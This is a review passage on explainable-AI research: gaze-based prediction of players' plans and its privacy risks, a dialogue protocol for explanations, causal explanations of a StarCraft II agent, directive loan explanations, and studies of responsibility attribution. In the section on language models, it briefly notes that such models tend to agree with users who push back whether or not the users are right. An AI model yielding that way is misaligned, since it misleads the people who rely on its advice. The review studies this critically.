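A written message is more private than a heatmap in one respect. A heatmap shows every glance at the board, including those unrelated to the player's plan, while a message can omit the raw gaze data. But the message still reveals the plan, which is what the player wants to hide, and the software was better than people at identifying it.

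Surveys suggest that many people would object to this kind of use. In *The Impact of Device Type, Data Practices, and Use Case Scenarios*, Bozkir, Bühler and colleagues (2025) asked 525 people in the United States and 525 in Germany about hypothetical uses of eye tracking in augmented reality. Participants were more comfortable when a use benefited them and less comfortable when other people could see their data. In the railway game, the observed player does not benefit, and another player can see their data. The survey supports this comparison only indirectly, because it covered inferences about matters such as health, identity and stress but not about a person's plans.

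People who are told about the tracking could refuse it, but those who accept may not be able to protect themselves. In *Covert Embodied Choice*, Gordon, Curran and colleagues (2021) asked people in virtual reality to choose one of two cards. Partway through, the researchers told participants that a program would try to predict each choice, and offered them a bonus for avoiding prediction.

A model trained on gaze and on head and hand movements predicted 92% of choices before the announcement and 73% afterwards. A second model, also trained on three earlier rounds from each person, still predicted about 80% of the later choices. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time. Around 60% of participants thought they had managed to influence the predictions, but only one person in the test group was predicted incorrectly more than half the time. Some became easier to predict, for example by consistently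 staring at the card they didn't want.

Technical protections mostly address other risks. *Lensless Gaze Is Not Private by Default* (2026) cites research that identified people from their eye movements alone. *Privacy Enhancement for Gaze Data Using a Noise-Infused Autoencoder* (2025) presents a way to add noise to gaze data so that it reveals less about personal traits but remains useful. This could hide a player's identity, but hiding the player's intentions from an intention-recognising agent would stop the agent from working.

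Another safeguard is to process gaze on the device that records it. *Reading Recognition in the Wild* (2025) takes this approach with smart glasses and acknowledges that eye movements can reveal intentions and emotional states. Restricting access to the recordings may not be enough. *EyeSpy* (2026) demonstrates that someone can infer gaze from the performance of a headset that adjusts its image quality to where the wearer is looking. Even a perfectly secure recording would not protect the observed player in the Melbourne game, because the agent tells the opponent what that player is planning.

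## Explanation as a dialogue, and later studies of understanding, trust and responsibility

Players could not reply to the 2019 assistant's written messages, so they could not ask about a prediction they doubted or about another city. The dialogue study gave players a chat window where they could question the agent and disagree with it. To decide how the agent should respond, Madumal and colleagues first examined how explanations proceed in real conversations.

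### From transcripts to a protocol

The team collected 398 explanation dialogues from 20 transcripts. Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Grounded Dialog Model for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, an early version of the study, describe the sources:

| Source | Who explains to whom | Dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists' interviews | Different people explain to the same interviewer | 88 |
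| Interviews with Malcolm Turnbull, then Australia's prime minister | One politician explains to different journalists | 30 |
| The 2016 Loebner Prize, a contest for humanlike chatbots | A chatbot explains to human judges | 68 |
| Eliza, an early chatbot | People explain to a chatbot | 17 |
| "Ask me anything" sessions on Reddit | Many people ask and many answer | 50 |
| US Supreme Court transcripts | One person explains to several questioners | 145 |

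They analysed the transcripts using grounded theory, a method in which researchers build categories from the data instead of starting with a hypothesis. They labelled each short stretch of text by hand, for example as a "why" question, an explanation or a counter-argument. They then grouped the 17 labels into five categories and worked out the order in which the labels tended to occur. A dialogue ended when someone asked a question on a new topic, so one court transcript could contain many dialogues.

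A typical dialogue contained several questions, explanations and acknowledgements. "What" questions were the most common, but this label covered every question that was neither "why" nor "how". People often argued with human explainers, except on Reddit, but almost never argued with chatbots. They also gave chatbots hardly any background to their questions, perhaps because they didn't expect a chatbot to understand it.

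The choice of sources probably influenced these results. More than a third of the dialogues come from a court, where lawyers argue, and a prime minister often explains a policy to defend it. Arguments may be less common when someone asks a colleague for help. The 85 dialogues with chatbots are also a poor guide to explainable AI, since these programs imitated conversation and had no decisions of their own to explain. Madumal and colleagues report no measure of how consistently different people would have applied the labels.

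### The permitted moves

The resulting protocol treats an explanation as a game in which two players, the explainer and the explainee, take turns to make moves. It uses an existing framework by Peter McBurney and Simon Parsons, which defines a type of dialogue as four sets of rules:

G = (Θ, R, T, CF)

Here Θ is the set of locutions, or permitted types of move. R determines which moves can follow which, T determines how the dialogue can end, and CF records what the speakers commit themselves to by speaking. Madumal and colleagues define Θ, R and T for an explanation dialogue and for an argument dialogue nested inside it.

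| | Explanation dialogue | Argument dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Locutions | Explain, affirm, further explain, return question | Affirm argument, counter-argument, further explain |
| Moves that can end it | Affirm, explain | Affirm argument, counter-argument |

An explanation dialogue usually opens with a question, though the explainer can also volunteer an explanation. After a question, the explainer must explain or ask for clarification. The explainee can then acknowledge the explanation, ask a follow-up question or object. An objection opens the argument dialogue, after which the explainer and explainee can return to the explanation or stop. They can repeat this cycle several times on the same topic.

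The protocol leaves commitments undefined because the team couldn't observe them in the transcripts. This is a significant gap for an agent that gives advice. The other rules restrict the type of move but not its content, so an agent could predict Houston in one message and rule it out in the next without breaking any of them.

### An exchange from the railway game

Madumal and colleagues illustrate the protocol with a conversation from their *Ticket to Ride* experiment. The agent begins an explanation dialogue without being asked, telling the player that the opponent is looking at the route from Duluth to Omaha and will try to extend it to Kansas City. The player responds with a return question, asking whether the opponent is going to Pittsburgh. In a further explanation, the agent predicts a path from Pittsburgh to Houston through Atlanta and adds that the opponent has looked at it repeatedly.

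The player disagrees and says the opponent is going to El Paso, which begins an argument. The agent affirms the argument, reporting that the opponent's gaze is now on El Paso and predicting a path there from Little Rock through Dallas. The argument and the whole dialogue then end.

The exchange gives the player information about two cities that the opening message didn't mention. But the agent yields to the player at once and never mentions Houston again. The opponent could be working on both paths, since each player starts with two tickets, or the earlier prediction could have been wrong. The player can't tell which. The agent also doesn't ask why the player suspects El Paso, though the player may have noticed something it missed.

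### Walton's test of understanding

The philosopher Douglas Walton had already proposed several models of explanation as dialogue. Madumal and colleagues compare their protocol with one that Walton developed with Floris Bex, which has ten components and also lets the explainee challenge an explanation. They argue that their protocol handles nested arguments and repeated rounds of explanation better, and that Walton's models are idealised and lack support from data.

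The most important difference is that Walton's model follows the explanation with an examination dialogue, which tests whether the explainee has understood and therefore whether the explanation succeeded. Madumal and colleagues found no such stage in their transcripts. The nearest equivalent in their protocol is the explainee's acknowledgement.

An acknowledgement is weak evidence of understanding, because people often say "OK" to be polite or to end a conversation. The protocol doesn't require one, since a dialogue can end as soon as the explainer has explained, which was the most common ending in every source except Reddit. This is a fair description of how people talk, but that doesn't mean a machine should end its explanations the same way. Interviewers and judges rarely need to prove that they have understood an answer, but someone about to act on a machine's advice might benefit from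 a check. Madumal and colleagues accept that the social process of explanation is meant to end in understanding, and Walton's extra stage tests whether the person has understood.

### How well the protocol fitted players' conversations

To test the protocol, the team had 14 people from one university, aged 23 to 31, play the railway game with an agent's help. Each player saw a heatmap of the opponent's gaze and could write to the agent at any time or ignore it. The hidden researcher who worded the software's predictions could also see which routes and cities the opponent had looked at most. When the researcher had no answer, the player got a standard reply that the agent could not help.

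The players produced 101 dialogues, about seven each, and 96 of them fitted the protocol. The other five did not fit because players overlapped their moves. In one, the player acknowledged an explanation, asked a follow-up question and then began an argument without waiting for the answer. Madumal and colleagues suggest allowing parallel moves in a later version of the protocol.

The test behind the 95% fit was easy to pass. The hidden researcher was following the protocol, so only the player could depart from it. The protocol allowed the player to acknowledge an explanation, ask about it, dispute it or say nothing, and a player was unlikely to do much else.

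Madumal and colleagues also didn't check how many of the same 101 dialogues would have fitted Walton's model or a simpler one with only questions and answers, so the result can't show that their protocol describes conversations better than those models. They didn't measure understanding or trust, so they can't say whether players benefited from being able to reply. The study does show that players will question and contradict an agent that seems able to respond, which hardly ever happened in the chatbot transcripts.

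### Conversational explanation with language models

Chatbots based on large language models can now do the hidden researcher's job of answering follow-up questions and responding to objections, generally without a fixed list of moves. In a single reply, a chatbot can concede one point, dispute another and ask a question, and users write in the same way. The Melbourne protocol couldn't handle this kind of overlap.

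The protocol might still be useful for checking a language model. Software could label each message and detect, for instance, that the model had failed to respond to an objection. The protocol would help less with two other problems. A language model can give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the prediction, so a modern version of the railway assistant would still need to supply it with the planner's evidence, as the hidden researcher did. Language models also tend to agree with users who push back, and the protocol counts agreement as a proper end to an argument whether or not the user is right.

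### Causal explanations and what people learned from them

In 2019 the group began a new project on explanation, funded by the Australian Research Council, a government body. The project's papers deal mainly with the content of explanations and test them on more people. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) measured understanding and trust, which the dialogue study had not. It appeared at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in 2020.

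Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, rewarding it for good results. The agent learns what to do but may have no explicit model of why its actions work. The team therefore gave the software a diagram of causes and effects in the strategy game StarCraft II. In the diagram, building supply depots leads to a larger army, which destroys more enemy units and buildings. During training, the software learned from the agent's experience how strongly each action affected each quantity.

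To answer a "why" question, the software follows the chain from the action to the reward and reports only the two ends. For a "why not" question, it compares the chain for the chosen action with the chain for the alternative and reports the difference. For example, if a user asks why the agent didn't build barracks, the software answers that the agent needs more supply depots to destroy more units and buildings.

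The experiment divided 120 people equally between four conditions: causal explanations, more detailed causal explanations, explanations that only named a relevant quantity, and no explanations. Participants watched clips of the game, and those who received explanations could choose "why" and "why not" questions. They then predicted the agent's next action in eight new clips, scoring two points for a correct answer and one for "I don't know".

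| Condition | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal explanations | 10.90 |
| Detailed causal explanations | 10.20 |
| Relevant quantity only | 8.97 |
| No explanations | 8.53 |

The basic causal explanations produced significantly better predictions than the relevant-quantity explanations (p = 0.034) or no explanation (p = 0.006), but the detailed version did not. The improvement was moderate, since someone who answered "I don't know" every time would have scored 8. Still, it is good evidence that the explanations taught people something about the agent.

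Participants also rated the causal explanations as significantly more complete, more satisfying and better in their level of detail than the relevant-quantity ones. Their ratings of their own understanding did not differ significantly between the two types, although their predictions did.

Trust didn't differ significantly either, as Madumal and colleagues acknowledge in their results, although the abstract includes it among the measures on which causal explanations did better. They suggest that trust may require more interaction, or that the agent was "simply not a trustworthy Starcraft II player". If the second explanation is right, the lack of an effect isn't a failure, because understanding a mediocre player better shouldn't make people trust it more.

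The method has a practical weakness because someone has to draw the causal diagram first. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (Yu, Ruan and Xing, 2023) removed this requirement with a system that learns the causal structure itself. *CausalXRL* (2026) also explains reinforcement learning through causal graphs and cites the Melbourne paper.

### Telling people how to change a decision

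Someone refused a loan may care less about the cause than about what to do next. A common approach is the counterfactual explanation, which describes a change that would have reversed the decision. For example, the applicant would have got the loan with an income of $51,000 instead of $48,000. In *Directive Explanations for Actionable Explainability in Machine Learning Applications*, Singh, Dourish and colleagues (2021) point out that this gives the applicant a target but no way to reach it. A directive explanation adds an action, which can be specific ("pay off your car loan") or general ("reduce your total debt").

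The team again used planning, with the applicant's current circumstances as the starting point and circumstances that would win approval as the goal. The software looks for actions that lead from one to the other, taking into account the cost of each action and the chance that it won't work. The model was only a proof of concept, and the researchers wrote the explanations for their study by hand.

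In the study, 54 people played loan officers and ranked three explanations for each of 15 decisions. Specific directives were their first choice 49% of the time, general directives 26% and counterfactuals without advice 25%. Preferences varied with the person and the case. When an applicant with an income of $30,000 needed to earn more than $42,000, some participants thought it condescending to suggest a better job or a second one. A journal version followed in 2023, according to the University of Melbourne profile.

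These participants were choosing what to tell somebody else. In a follow-up, *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI*, Singh, Miller and colleagues (2024) asked 165 people to imagine being either a loan applicant or the manager of an employee who was likely to resign. One group compared pairs of explanations and judged directives more actionable than counterfactuals. A separate group rated each explanation on seven questions, and directives did significantly better on only two questions about loans and one about employees. In both settings, directives made it easier to break an action into steps, but they were no better at helping people identify a feasible action. One participant remarked that most people already know how to improve a credit score.

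Neither study observed anyone trying to change a real decision, and people's opinions of an explanation can be a poor guide to its usefulness. In *Credit where credit is due* (2025), Britain's Financial Conduct Authority tested whether people could spot errors in an algorithm's credit decisions. Participants' reports of their own ability did not match their judgement, and extra information about the algorithm could make them worse at challenging errors. The effect of an explanation also depended on whether the error lay in the data or in the algorithm's logic.

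### Who people hold responsible

*Responsibility Attribution in Human Interactions with Everyday AI Systems* (Brailsford, Vetere and Velloso, 2025) examined how people assign responsibility for decisions that a person and an AI system make together. The study varied whether the outcome was good or bad, and whether its 321 participants took the perspective of the person involved or of an observer. Overall, participants tended to attribute more responsibility to the AI system.

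The study concerns how people perceive responsibility, not who should bear it morally or legally. These perceptions matter to designers because people who regard the system as responsible may feel less need to check its advice. Joe Brailsford, a doctoral student in Melbourne's human-computer interaction lab, hopes to use such findings to shape guidelines for responsible products, according to his profile (*Joe Brailsford*) on the website of ADM+S, an Australian research centre for automated decision-making.

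*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) complicates the result. It reports four studies, with 1,801 participants in total, about mistakes with moral consequences. Participants assigned more responsibility to a human working with an AI system than to a human working with another human, even when they imagined themselves in that position. The proposed reason is that people see AI as less autonomous, which makes the human seem more responsible.

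The two findings do not necessarily conflict, because they rest on different comparisons. Brailsford and colleagues compared the AI with its human partner, while the 2026 studies compared humans who had different kinds of partner. Unlike the earlier study, the 2026 studies covered only serious mistakes for which it was unclear who was to blame. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), which cites the Melbourne study, extends the question to cases where someone misuses an AI system or the system pursues the wrong goal.
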